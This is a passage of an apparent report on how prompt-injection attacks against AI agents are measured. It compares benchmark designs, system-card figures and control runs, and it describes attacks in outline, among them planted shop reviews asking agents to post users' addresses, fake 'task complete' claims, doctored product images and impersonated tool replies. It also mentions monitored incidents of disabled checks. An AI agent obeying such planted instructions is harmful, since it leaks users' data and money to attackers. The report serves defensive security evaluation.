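The gap shows that tests with fixed templates can badly underestimate how often an attacker who adapts will succeed, much as CAISI found. Syros and colleagues chose goals for which they already had a confirmed attack, so 86.7% is not the chance that MUZZLE will break a new agent. Their main experiment gives a better idea. In 55 runs against an agent using GPT-4o, covering 11 combinations of website and attacker's goal, MUZZLE achieved the goal 18 times (33%), and the agent at least began to pursue it in 43 runs.

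GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, and none of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection. The study is therefore better evidence of how much adapting an attack helps the attacker than of how vulnerable current agents are.

### What developers report

Developers publish results for newer models in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before or at its release. The table lists several recent injection results. A dash marks a condition that was not reported with the figure.

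| Model | Type of test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 200 | Active | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | – | 2.09% |
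| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | – | – | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from the February 2026 card, as reported by VentureBeat. They are unusually informative because Anthropic varied the type of work, the number of attempts and the safeguards separately. With 200 attempts, the safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate by about a quarter, but it stayed above half. The coding agent resisted every attempt even without added safeguards. A single rate for "Claude Opus 4.6" would hide these differences, which are much larger than those between many competing models.

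Digital Applied (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's June card. As quoted, 0.41% could be a share of scenarios or of attempts. An attacker with 200 attempts almost always fails if it is a share of scenarios, but succeeds 56% of the time if each attempt has a 0.41% chance and attempts are independent. A buyer needs to know which Anthropic means before comparing Fable 5 with anything else.

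Rankings can also change with the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. But on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

The result for GPT-6 Sol comes from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), which also reports 99.99% resistance to direct injection. About 3 in 100 indirect attacks (2.87%) therefore succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. An agent that reads suppliers' emails is mainly exposed to indirect attacks. However, we cannot compare the 2.87% with either the 17.8% or the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 without knowing the number of attempts.

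The competition provides a measurement of Google's models from outside the company. Gemini 3 Pro failed against 16% of the replayed attacks, a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. The replay used only attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model, so these rates measure something different from the earlier figures.

Each figure in the table applies only to the model named beside it, and several of these models already have successors. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November 2026 card, which again has a section on prompt injection in agents.

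OpenAI keeps attacks and ordinary failures partly separate. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and attempts to talk the model out of its rules under "Robustness", and covers hallucinations in a separate section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has much the same structure. OpenAI uses "robustness" to mean resistance to attack, while Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean coping with faults and rewording, so their robustness findings are not directly comparable. OpenAI does test models with a broken search tool, but the GPT-6 Astra card puts that test in a section on deceiving users.

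### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers sometimes describe a test by the number of attacks it included, but a large number may mean much less than it seems if many of the attacks are variants of one another.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Both attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each program's successful attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

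PISmith's collection of attacks was larger but produced the weaker defence. In the worst of the three tests, attackers hijacked the copy trained on it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training method and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons.

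Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the test had only 40 tasks, so the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other three differences are one or two tasks each and could easily be chance. On Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The experiment shows that a higher count does not guarantee a better defence, but it is too small to show that a higher count usually makes the defence worse.

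He and colleagues think repetition is part of the explanation. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, so RL-Hammer could satisfy the measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant sentences.

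To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a small set of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained attacks from an unrelated source. For RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.2 early in training, and for PISmith's it stopped rising after the first two rounds. When they rewarded a program for finding new strategies, the score reached about 0.6. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the two collections may differ in other ways that affect training.

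Repetition also weakens the statistics of a test that an agent passes. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups of similar members. If *n* attacks fall into groups of size *m*, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent attacks:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the purchasing agent resists 200 attacks, made up of 20 variants of each of 10 ideas, and the outcomes for variants of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 attacks are then equivalent to 200/10.5, or about 19, independent attacks. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 1.5% with 200 independent attacks, but it is roughly 15% with 19. Even that limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source, and an attacker may use an idea that wasn't tested.

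The public competition has a similar problem. Its organisers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, which catches exact copies but misses copies that differ by even a comma. They acknowledge that some participants may have made many attempts with a single strategy, and they left these in because they saw no clearly right way to remove them. MUZZLE's total of 44 attacks is also a count of successful runs, which cover only 19 combinations of attacker's goal, model and agent design.

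### Why the rates cannot be compared or added

The published rates answer different questions, as their inputs and denominators show.

| Source | Who or what supplied the inputs | What counts as a failure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Benchmark designers, with random faults and rewording | The agent does not complete the task | Runs of a task |
| Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 | Ordinary work | Incidents involving disabled checks | Completions |
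| Dziemian and colleagues | People competing for prizes | A harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | Attempts |
| Syros and colleagues | A program that revises its attacks | The attacker's goal, fully achieved | Runs against selected goals |

Suppose the purchasing agent sends 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments to the wrong account, and 2% of fraudulent emails succeed in an attack test. It would be wrong to conclude that fraud is 20 times as great a problem as error, because one rate is per payment and the other is per fraudulent email. Adding them gives 2.1%, which is not a percentage of anything. To combine them, the company needs to know how often each situation arises:

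expected wrong payments = (payments × error rate) + (attack attempts × ASR)

With 100,000 payments and 50 fraudulent emails a year, the company should expect about 100 wrong payments from errors and 1 from fraud. If the same agent, with the same two test results, received 50,000 fraudulent emails a year, the company should still expect about 100 wrong payments from errors, but 1,000 from fraud.

The company can look up the number of payments in its accounts, but it has to guess the number of attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that organisations rarely record how much an AI system was used, so even for ordinary failures they have incident counts but no rates. The 2% from the attack test may not hold over 50,000 emails if the attacker adapts.

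## What do current agent security tests count, and what do they mix together?

An agent security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with attacks planted in them. Its main result is usually an attack success rate, and readers tend to assume that the agent resisted the attack in all the other runs. Suppose testers send the purchasing agent a fraudulent email in 200 runs, and it pays the thief in 30 of them, a rate of 15%. In 60 of the other 170 runs, the agent may have settled the invoice without opening the email. In another 40, it may have tried to pay the thief but filled in the transfer form incorrectly. Only the remaining 70 runs would then show resistance, because in those the agent read the instruction and ignored it.

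The opposite error is false blame, which means blaming the attack for harm the agent would have done anyway. Suppose the testers count every wrong payment as a successful attack, and in 4 more runs the agent misreads a digit and pays someone unconnected to the fraud. The rate rises to 17%, although the attacker gained nothing from those four payments. One test can contain both errors, and the published rate does not show how large either one is.

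### What seven benchmarks count

*InjecAgent* (2024) gives a model a tool's output with an attack already in it and tests what the model does next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses longer tasks. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 27 attacker goals in four simulated workplaces, for a total of 629 test cases. A small program for each goal inspects the accounts and inboxes afterwards. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) covers more kinds of attack, including some in which the attacker alters the user's own request.

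Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, planted instructions on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers manage projects. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, attacked agents through their tools, some of which had misleading names, descriptions or replies. The agents connected to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

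*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated user who talks to the agent during the task. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) hid attacks in and around skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful attack | Denominator | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | The agent carries out the attacker's goal | 629 pairs of user task and attacker's goal | User tasks without an attack; attackers' goals as ordinary requests |
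| InjecAgent | The agent makes the tool calls the attacker wanted | All outputs, or only valid ones | None |
| Agent Security Bench | The agent uses the attacker's tool | Attack tasks | User tasks without an attack |
| WASP | The agent completes the attacker's goal; starting on it is a separate measure | Attacked runs | None for the attacker's goal |
| MCP Security Bench | The attacker's change appears in the agent's workspace | 2,000 attack instances | None; task completion only under attack |
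| DUMA-Bench | The agent violates any of the task's assertions | All runs | A few legitimate requests, counted in the same total |
| SkillSafetyBench | A program finds the intended unsafe behaviour in the files and logs | 155 cases | Original tasks without an attack, for 60 cases |

The attack-free runs in AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and SkillSafetyBench measure whether the agent completes its ordinary task. Testers also need to measure how often the agent takes the harmful action without an attack, to avoid attributing ordinary errors to an attack.

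### Failed attacks that look like resistance

Evtimov and colleagues recorded whether the agent started following the attacker's instructions and whether it finished. Attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal, which the researchers call "security by incompetence". The agent that MUZZLE attacked also began the attacker's task far more often than it finished it.

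A benchmark that counts only completed attacker goals gives the same result for an agent that ignores an attack and one that obeys it but fails to finish. For example, an attacker on GitLab might want the agent to create an access key, and the agent might open the settings but get lost before it finds the right page, so it does no harm. A better model will get lost less often, so a company that upgrades could see more of these attacks succeed.

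In an extreme case from AgentDojo, the attacker's goal was to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 0% of runs against GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two things. A run in which it sent only the email would count as a failed attack, even though the user's data had leaked.

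MCP Security Bench suggests that a model's score depends on its skill. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 61% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1. Llama also completed only 34% of the users' tasks under attack, while DeepSeek completed 86%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker's tasks require tool calls too, so a model that is bad at using tools fails at both the attacker's tasks and the user's. Skill seems to matter more than size, since Qwen3 8B completed more of the users' tasks than the larger Qwen3 30B (51% compared with 33%), and attacks on it also succeeded more often (47% compared with 27%).

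However, Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger models are better at following instructions, which may make them more likely to obey an attacker. That would make them less resistant to attacks, but success rates cannot distinguish lower resistance from greater skill. GPT-5's results are easier to interpret. It completed 84% of the users' tasks, so it could clearly use the tools, but attacks in which a tool's reply impersonated the user succeeded only 0.3% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 appears to be genuinely resistant to that attack, but not to all attacks. When a tool asked for information it didn't need, GPT-5 supplied it in 99% of runs.

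An agent that completes more tasks can also be less vulnerable to attacks. In SkillSafetyBench, MiniMax-M2.7 in the Codex harness completed 17.4% of tasks, and 33.5% of attacks on it succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness completed 40.0% of tasks, and 15.5% of attacks succeeded. A tester therefore can't correct for skill with a fixed formula and has to measure it for each agent.

An attack also fails if the agent never reads it. WASP's ordinary task is to post a comment on an issue (a problem report in a software project) saying that the team is working on it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the attack. They changed the task so that the correct comment depended on whether the description mentioned critical data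 loss.

Nikolić and colleagues also rewrote the attacks and replaced the original issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief", with less suspicious ones. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, but the strengthened version succeeded 17% of the time, or on about 2 of the attacker's 12 goals, against an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4. A score of zero on an old benchmark may therefore only mean that the attacks are out of date. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the result does not show how much of the increase came from making the agent read the description.

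*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) groups its tests by how much the user's task depends on text an attacker could write. The table gives the attack success rates for an agent without special protection.

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks adapted from WASP, solvable without reading the attack | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 65 tasks that require the agent to deal with the attack | 46.2% | 38.5% |

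Exposure may not explain the whole gap. The 65 tasks also used different attack texts, which presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. And because these agents work from screenshots, an attack may be on the screen even if the task does not depend on it. But a company that had seen only the 4.8% figure would have badly underestimated the risk for an agent that must read suppliers' emails to do its job.

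In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues made it less likely that an agent would never encounter the attack. They worked out a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task and planted the attacks in the results of those calls. An agent that completes the task with different calls can still miss them.

Low exposure to attacks can also be mistaken for caution. Jin and colleagues found that attacks using misleading examples, summaries or reference material succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 19% for attacks using the programs and settings that run the agent's code. They suggest that agents are more careful about changes to how programs run. This may be right, but the second rate would also be lower if agents seldom used the compromised programs or could not complete the extra steps.

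### Ordinary failures that look like attacks

AgentDojo has three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves without an attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task and the attack has no harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary errors miscounted as successful attacks probably don't inflate the targeted rate much, because most of the attack goals are too specific to be met by accident. An agent will hardly ever email a security code to one particular stranger by mistake. If the testers of the purchasing agent count only payments to the thief's account, a misread digit would inflate the rate only if it produced that exact account number.

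Utility under attack is more of a problem because it mixes failures caused by the attack with ordinary errors. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes subtract it from 1 and report the result as the "untargeted attack success rate". When they published AgentDojo, no model solved more than 66% of the tasks without an attack, so this rate would have been about a third or more even if the planted text had been a blank line.

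Comparing utility under attack with benign utility is more informative. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points under attack. Because the user tasks are the same in both conditions, a drop of that size is good evidence that the attacks stopped agents from completing work they would otherwise have completed. Debenedetti and colleagues use utility under attack to measure robustness to denial-of-service attacks, which aim only to stop a system from working, and the comparison suits that purpose.

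The drop in success rate does not show how many runs the attack changed. Suppose an agent solves 80% of cases without an attack and 65% with one. The attack may have made the agent fail in 15% of cases and left the other outcomes unchanged. But agents' results vary from run to run, so the 35% of cases that failed under attack could all have succeeded without it, while the 20% that failed without it succeeded under attack. The drop is 15 points in both scenarios.

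Utility under attack also does not measure harm. It falls by the same amount whether the agent notices the attack and stops work or carries out both the user's task and the attacker's.

Small drops from benign utility to utility under attack need care, because the two averages weight the tasks differently. Benign utility counts each user task once. Utility under attack counts each task once for every attacker's goal in its workplace, so each banking task counts nine times and each task in the office chat program Slack counts five times. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the Slack tasks, 50% of the banking tasks and 70% of the others, and ignores every attack. Its benign utility is 68.9/97, or 71.0%, and its utility under attack is 432.5/629, or 68.8%, a drop of more than two points caused entirely by the weighting.

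DUMA-Bench is more likely to count an ordinary error as a successful attack. Each task has a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true when the task ends, for example that no customer received a refund without an identity check. Some assertions require an action instead of forbidding one. Aleksandrov and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent violates any assertion, so their attack success rate is 1 − pass^1. In τ-bench, pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, which measures reliability without an attacker.

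A few of the 35 tasks are legitimate requests. In one, a customer passes the identity check and asks for a refund. In another, the agent must handle a harmless internal announcement. Failing to do something such a task requires raises the attack success rate, even though no attacker has gained anything.

Breakdowns may also raise the attack success rate. With the simulated user, 806 of 1,960 runs failed, which gives the published rate of 41.1%. In 108 runs, the conversation ended after too many errors or at the step limit. If all 108 were among the failures, they would make up about 13% of the runs reported as successful attacks.

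Some safe answers also count as failures. For 18% of the failed runs, the verdict depended on a language model's judgement of what the agent had said. Aleksandrov and colleagues checked 60 of the model's judgements and found 4 doubtful or wrong. In most of the doubtful cases, the agent had behaved safely but had not mentioned the rule named in the assertion.

The published totals are not detailed enough to show how much of the 41.1% is ordinary failure. Many of the assertions forbid serious harm, such as leaking a customer's passport details, so it would be wrong to conclude that most of it is. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured 26.9% without the simulated user, but that figure cannot serve as a baseline for ordinary failure because the attacks were present in those runs too. They present the difference between 26.9% and 41.1% as the combined effect of a more interactive setting and do not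 attribute it to any one cause.

### Partial remedies

*InjecAgent* reports one attack success rate for all outputs and another for valid outputs only, which excludes outputs that, for example, do not follow the format the harness needs. If 40 of 100 outputs are invalid and 15 attacks succeed, the two rates are 15% and 25%. The second rate avoids the most obvious kind of false credit, which is counting an invalid output as resistance to the attack. The model also receives the attack in every test, so no attack fails because the model never saw it.

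A well-formed tool call is a low standard of competence. Some attackers' goals in AgentDojo take up to 20 steps, and a model that formats one call correctly may be unable to complete them. Excluding invalid outputs could also hide some of an attack's effect, if the planted text caused the garbled output.

AgentDojo has a better check on competence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also runs the attackers' goals by themselves, as though the user had requested them. If the agent fails to complete a goal even then, its failure to complete it under attack is not evidence of resistance. Success is less conclusive, because an agent may manage a task when it is the only one but not in the middle of another. A model might also refuse some goals, such as sending a colleague a phishing link, no matter who asks, and a tester could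 mistake the refusal for inability.

MCP Security Bench and Agent Security Bench combine task completion and resistance in a score called net resilient performance (NRP). In MCP Security Bench it is:

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

PUA, or performance under attack, is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes while under attack. NRP improves on ASR alone because an agent that does nothing has the best possible ASR (0%) but the worst possible NRP (also 0%). However, NRP can differ from the share of runs in which the agent both completes the user's task and resists the attack. Suppose PUA and ASR are both 50%, so NRP is 25%. That share is 50% if the agent completes the task in exactly the runs where it resists the attack, but zero if it completes the task only in the runs where it obeys the attacker.

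*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* uses task completion without an attack in this formula. Zhang and colleagues argue that this figure would not carry over to their own tests, where malicious tools compete with genuine ones, because an attack-free run has no such competition. That is a good reason to leave it out of the formula, but they could still have measured it and reported it separately.

Jin and colleagues compared runs with and without an attack for 60 of their cases, using GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness. The agent fully completed 50.0% of the tasks without an attack and 31.7% with one. Attacks also succeeded in some runs where the agent fully completed the user's task, so Jin and colleagues conclude that their attack success rate does not merely reflect task failure.

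An attack success rate calculated only over completed tasks excludes runs in which the agent broke down. It also excludes every run in which the attack kept the agent from finishing the user's task, and those may be the most serious. Even when the agent completes the task, that doesn't prove the attack caused the harm. For example, seven of the 155 cases concern hidden or missing audit records, and a careless agent might leave gaps in a log without being attacked.

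*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures engagement separately from success. For attacks planted in web pages, it records whether the agent clicks the planted button or link and whether the attacker's goal is still in effect at the end of the run. Agents clicked planted pop-ups in 52.4% of runs, but the attacks succeeded in only 17.1%. A tester who saw only the success rate might have thought that the agents ignored the pop-ups in more than 80% of runs.

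Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, engaged with planted web content in only 4.1% and 1.9% of runs, so these attacks rarely failed because the agent clicked and then failed to carry out the rest of the attack. Direct injections, which added text to the user's own instruction, succeeded about a third of the time against the same two models, so avoiding planted content did not indicate general resistance.

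Measuring engagement still does not show whether an agent saw the button and ignored it or never saw it. ANGLER, Huang and colleagues' attack program, uses this distinction to decide whether to move the planted text or rewrite it, much as MUZZLE does. Testers could report the same breakdown to a company defending its agent.

Huang and colleagues also confirmed before each run that the attacker's goal had not already been met. This prevents a leftover setting from counting as a successful attack, but the agent might still have changed the setting during the run for reasons unrelated to the attack. They ran the same user tasks without attacks and found that agents completed 61.9% of them, compared with 44.4% under ANGLER's attacks. They could also have used the attack-free runs to check how often agents met the attacker's goal without an attack.

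Seip and colleagues also report a useful failure rate for attacks that try to replace a value, such as a recipient's address. It is the share of runs in which neither the user nor the attacker gets what they want. With Qwen3.8-27B, the agent they designed to resist injection never adopted the attacker's value, but it failed in this way in 49.1% of runs. An attack success rate of zero would not have shown these failures.

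### Total risk to the user

One reasonable defense of these benchmarks is that users care about the total risk of harm. An agent too incompetent to complete a theft is less dangerous, at least for now, and a customer whose passport details leak is no better off if the cause was an ordinary mistake. Evtimov and colleagues deliberately tested complete attacks because they considered isolated steps unrealistic, and they call on researchers to demonstrate attacks that control the agent more consistently. Aleksandrov and colleagues point out that the factors they did not separate usually occur together in real use.

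This is a good argument for a buyer who has to choose between two agents today. Total risk is a legitimate quantity, and a buyer can measure it without attributing individual failures. But it depends on how often attacks arrive and how often the agent does harm without one, as well as on the attack success rate. A benchmark with an attack in every run can't measure harm that occurs without an attack, which may account for most of a company's losses if fraud is rare. Even a company with no interest in attribution therefore needs attack-free runs that use the same definition of harm.

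The company does need to separate the causes to predict the effect of a change. A more capable model may carry out an attacker's instructions that the current model is too incompetent to follow. If the company removes the attack from every fraudulent invoice, the rate of harm on those invoices will fall only to roughly the rate on honest ones, because the agent will still misread some digits.

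## How large is the mixing in studies that ran controls?

Control runs, which repeat a task without the attack, are becoming more common in agent security. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, runs each test set-up without an attack and with every attack that fits it. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), which studies fraud against coding agents, includes a condition with no malicious injection. Three other studies from 2026 quantify how much of an attack success rate comes from something other than the model's response to the attack.

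### Planted reviews in an online shop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built StakeBench, a set of 264 attacks on agents that shop for a user in a simulated online store. Most of the attacks are hidden in product reviews, where any customer could put them, and the rest alter the user's own request. In one review, the attacker claims that the seller's shipping system has failed and asks the agent to post the user's address publicly. In another, the attacker recommends a particular product in place of the one the user wanted. They ran every attack three times on each combination of two agents (NanoBrowser and BrowserUse) and two models (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), for 3,168 runs in total. The attacks through reviews succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination.

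To find out how many attacks failed because BrowserUse resisted them, Wang and colleagues changed the page on which the agent started. The attack tried to make the agent buy a different product. It succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started on the shop's homepage and had to find the product itself, and in 97.2% when the agent started at the planted text.

This attack works only if the agent reaches the review and then obeys the text in it. If the agent obeys 97.2% of the time regardless of how it got there, it reached the review in about 73% of the full runs (0.708/0.972). Out of 100 full runs, about 29 attacks would fail, 27 because the agent never reached the review and 2 because it read the review and ignored the text. If a benchmark reported only the full runs, the agent would appear to resist 29% of attacks, about ten times the 2.8% measured at the review.

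This calculation assumes that the starting point does not affect how likely the agent is to obey the planted text. An agent that starts at that text has done less work on the user's task, which might make it easier to divert. Wang and colleagues examined the run records and think the gap comes from failures before the agent reached the text, but they do not report the number of runs that reached it, which would settle the matter. The test also covers only one agent and one type of attack.

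The detailed results for another purchase attack support their explanation. BrowserUse with GPT-5 bought the attacker's product in every run, while BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in 63.9%. Gemini's lower rate is weak evidence of resistance, because in 30.6% of its runs the agent failed to complete the shopping task at all. Buying the attacker's product counted as completing the task, because the user had allowed substitutes that reviewers recommended. That leaves about 6% of runs in which Gemini finished shopping without buying the attacker's product.

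### The same shop without the planted text

Some of Gemini's breakdowns may have been effects of the attack. Wang and colleagues therefore took 60 of the cases, covering five of the 13 review attacks, and ran them three times per combination without the planted text. The attacks had caused a good deal of disruption. Without them, the agents failed to complete the user's task properly 16 to 27 percentage points less often, and erratic behaviour, such as going round in circles, was 1 to 15 points less common.

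However, the published results give only these differences. A rise of 17 points could be from 0% to 17% or from 40% to 57%, and a company would want to know which. The five attacks chosen for the control also seem to have been more disruptive than average. For BrowserUse with GPT-5, the difference was 20.6 points, but its total rate of disruption across all 13 review attacks was only 19.2%.

The reruns also don't measure how often the attacker's goal came about without an attack. That rate is surely close to zero for many of the goals, as in AgentDojo, but this is less obvious for purchases. One of the purchase attacks counts as a success whenever the agent buys the attacker's product, even if nothing links the purchase to the planted review. In a separate test, purchase attacks worked more than twice as often when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted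 (71% against 31% on BrowserUse). Agents are also most likely to choose products in that category without an attack.

The success rates also contain some scoring error. GPT-5 judged every run, including those in which it was the agent, and its verdicts on attack success matched those of human reviewers 90.7% of the time. If agents reach the attacker's goal by accident in a few per cent of runs, a scoring error of this size could hide those accidents.

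### A doctored picture

One small experiment in the same study does measure the unprompted rate. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserUse with GPT-5 to choose the best of three packs of Diet Pepsi, 30 times per condition. They then added false signs of popularity, such as bestseller badges, to the picture of the 15-pack and changed nothing else.

| Pack chosen | Original picture | Doctored picture | Doctored picture, low rating shown |
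|---|---|---|---|
| 12-pack | 70.0% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| 8-pack | 20.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 15-pack (the target) | 10.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |

The agent chose the 15-pack in 3 of 30 runs with the original picture and in 23 of 30 with the doctored one, so the attack added about 67 percentage points. A benchmark without the original-picture runs would report an attack success rate of 76.7%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, roughly 43 to 80 points, and it applies only to these three packs. The effect of the picture is still much too large to be due to chance, and the 10-point correction for ordinary choices is small in comparison.

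The correction matters more when the attack is weak. With a low rating next to the doctored picture, the agent chose the 15-pack 7 times, only 4 more than with the original picture and no rating. Chance could easily produce that gap. The study also has no runs with the original picture and a low rating, so the picture's effect in that condition can't be separated from the rating's.

### Pairing each attack with a harmless task

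Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, looked for capability failures, meaning attacks that fail only because the agent could not have carried out the action. Their framework, WebTrap Farm, has 505 attack tasks. In 160, the user asks for something harmful; in 158, a web page contains a prompt injection; and in 187, the page has a deceptive design, such as a pop-up or a pre-ticked box. Each attack has a harmless twin that needs the same clicks and typing. If the attack tries to make the agent download a suspicious file, for instance, the twin removes the malicious content and asks the agent to click the download button.

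When an attack fails, Wu and colleagues check the twin. If the agent managed the twin, they count the failed attack as a successful defence. If it failed at the twin too, they count a capability failure and leave the case out of the attack success rate. (*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), which supplied the deceptive pages, has no twins and instead sorts failed attacks into refusals, timeouts, blocks and invalid outputs.)

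The evaluation covered six open-source harnesses, each with seven models. Skyvern 2.0 had a corrected attack success rate of 42.0%, and Agent-E had the lowest of the six, at 20.2%. Wu and colleagues also report the share of tasks that were not capability failures, which was 85.3% for Skyvern 2.0 and 61.3% for Agent-E. Multiplying the two figures for each harness gives its uncorrected attack success rate, and the shares of the other outcomes can be calculated from the same two figures.

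| Share of all attack tasks | Skyvern 2.0 | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeded | 35.8% | 12.4% |
| The attack failed, but the agent managed the twin | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| The agent failed at both | 14.8% | 38.7% |

Skyvern 2.0 looks almost three times as vulnerable as Agent-E without the correction, and about twice as vulnerable with it. Capability failures made up 23% of the failed attacks on Skyvern 2.0 and 44% of those on Agent-E.

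Surprisingly, the middle row shows that the two harnesses defended against attacks on nearly the same share of tasks. Agent-E's 23-point advantage in the first row is matched by 24 more points of capability failures in the last. Whether Agent-E is the safer design depends on how it would have behaved in those failed tasks if it had been able to do them.

### Does the correction go too far?

Leaving out the capability failures assumes that those attacks would succeed against a more competent Agent-E as often as the others did, about 20% of the time. If none of them succeeded, Agent-E's overall attack success rate would be 12.4%, and if all of them did, it would be 51.1%. The same limits for Skyvern 2.0 are 35.8% and 50.6%. These ranges overlap, so the results do not strictly prove that Agent-E would still be safer if both harnesses could do every task. However, for Agent-E to lose that advantage,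 attacks would have to succeed much more often on the excluded tasks than on the rest.

The correction may also be biased upwards, because Wu and colleagues use the twin only when the attack has failed. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks and the agent completes the twin on 60, with the two results independent. Of the 70 failed attacks, 28 would also have a failed twin. Excluding these gives a corrected rate of 30/72, or 42%. But among the 60 tasks with a successful twin, 18 attacks succeeded, or 30%. The correction adds 12 points only because it excludes tasks with a failed twin when the attack failed but keeps them when it succeeded.

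In practice the results for the two versions are connected, since an agent that cannot fill in a form will fail at both every time. The size of the bias depends on how often individual tasks flip between success and failure from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero and repeated the full benchmark three times with two of the models. The standard deviation averaged 1.73 percentage points. This suggests that the totals are stable, but individual tasks can still flip in opposite directions and cancel out. Checking the twin for every task, including those where the attack succeeded, would measure the bias.

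The twins also share a weakness with AgentDojo's competence check, because both can count a refusal as inability. If an agent declines out of caution to give a website camera access, both with and without an attack, the scoring counts it as incompetent.

The twin also causes an error in the opposite direction, because it names the action outright, while in the attack the agent must first come across the malicious element. An agent that passes the twin but never notices the element in the attack is counted as having defended itself. Wu and colleagues' analysis of where defences took effect includes "Attack Unaware" among the safe outcomes. WebTrap Farm therefore corrects for capability but not for exposure, which StakeBench found to be a large problem.

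Wu and colleagues tested how much their conclusions depend on the excluded cases by relabelling the capability failures in extreme ways and refitting their statistical model of the outcomes. The harness, the model and their interaction all still had significant effects, with *p*-values below 10<sup>−39</sup>. This is strong evidence that the choice of harness affects security, but it does not put limits on the rates for Agent-E or Skyvern 2.0. With 505 tasks on 42 combinations, even a modest effect would have a tiny *p*-value. In a further test, the capability failures themselves depended on the harness and the model, so excluding them changes some agents' results much more than others'.

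### Pages with no attack text

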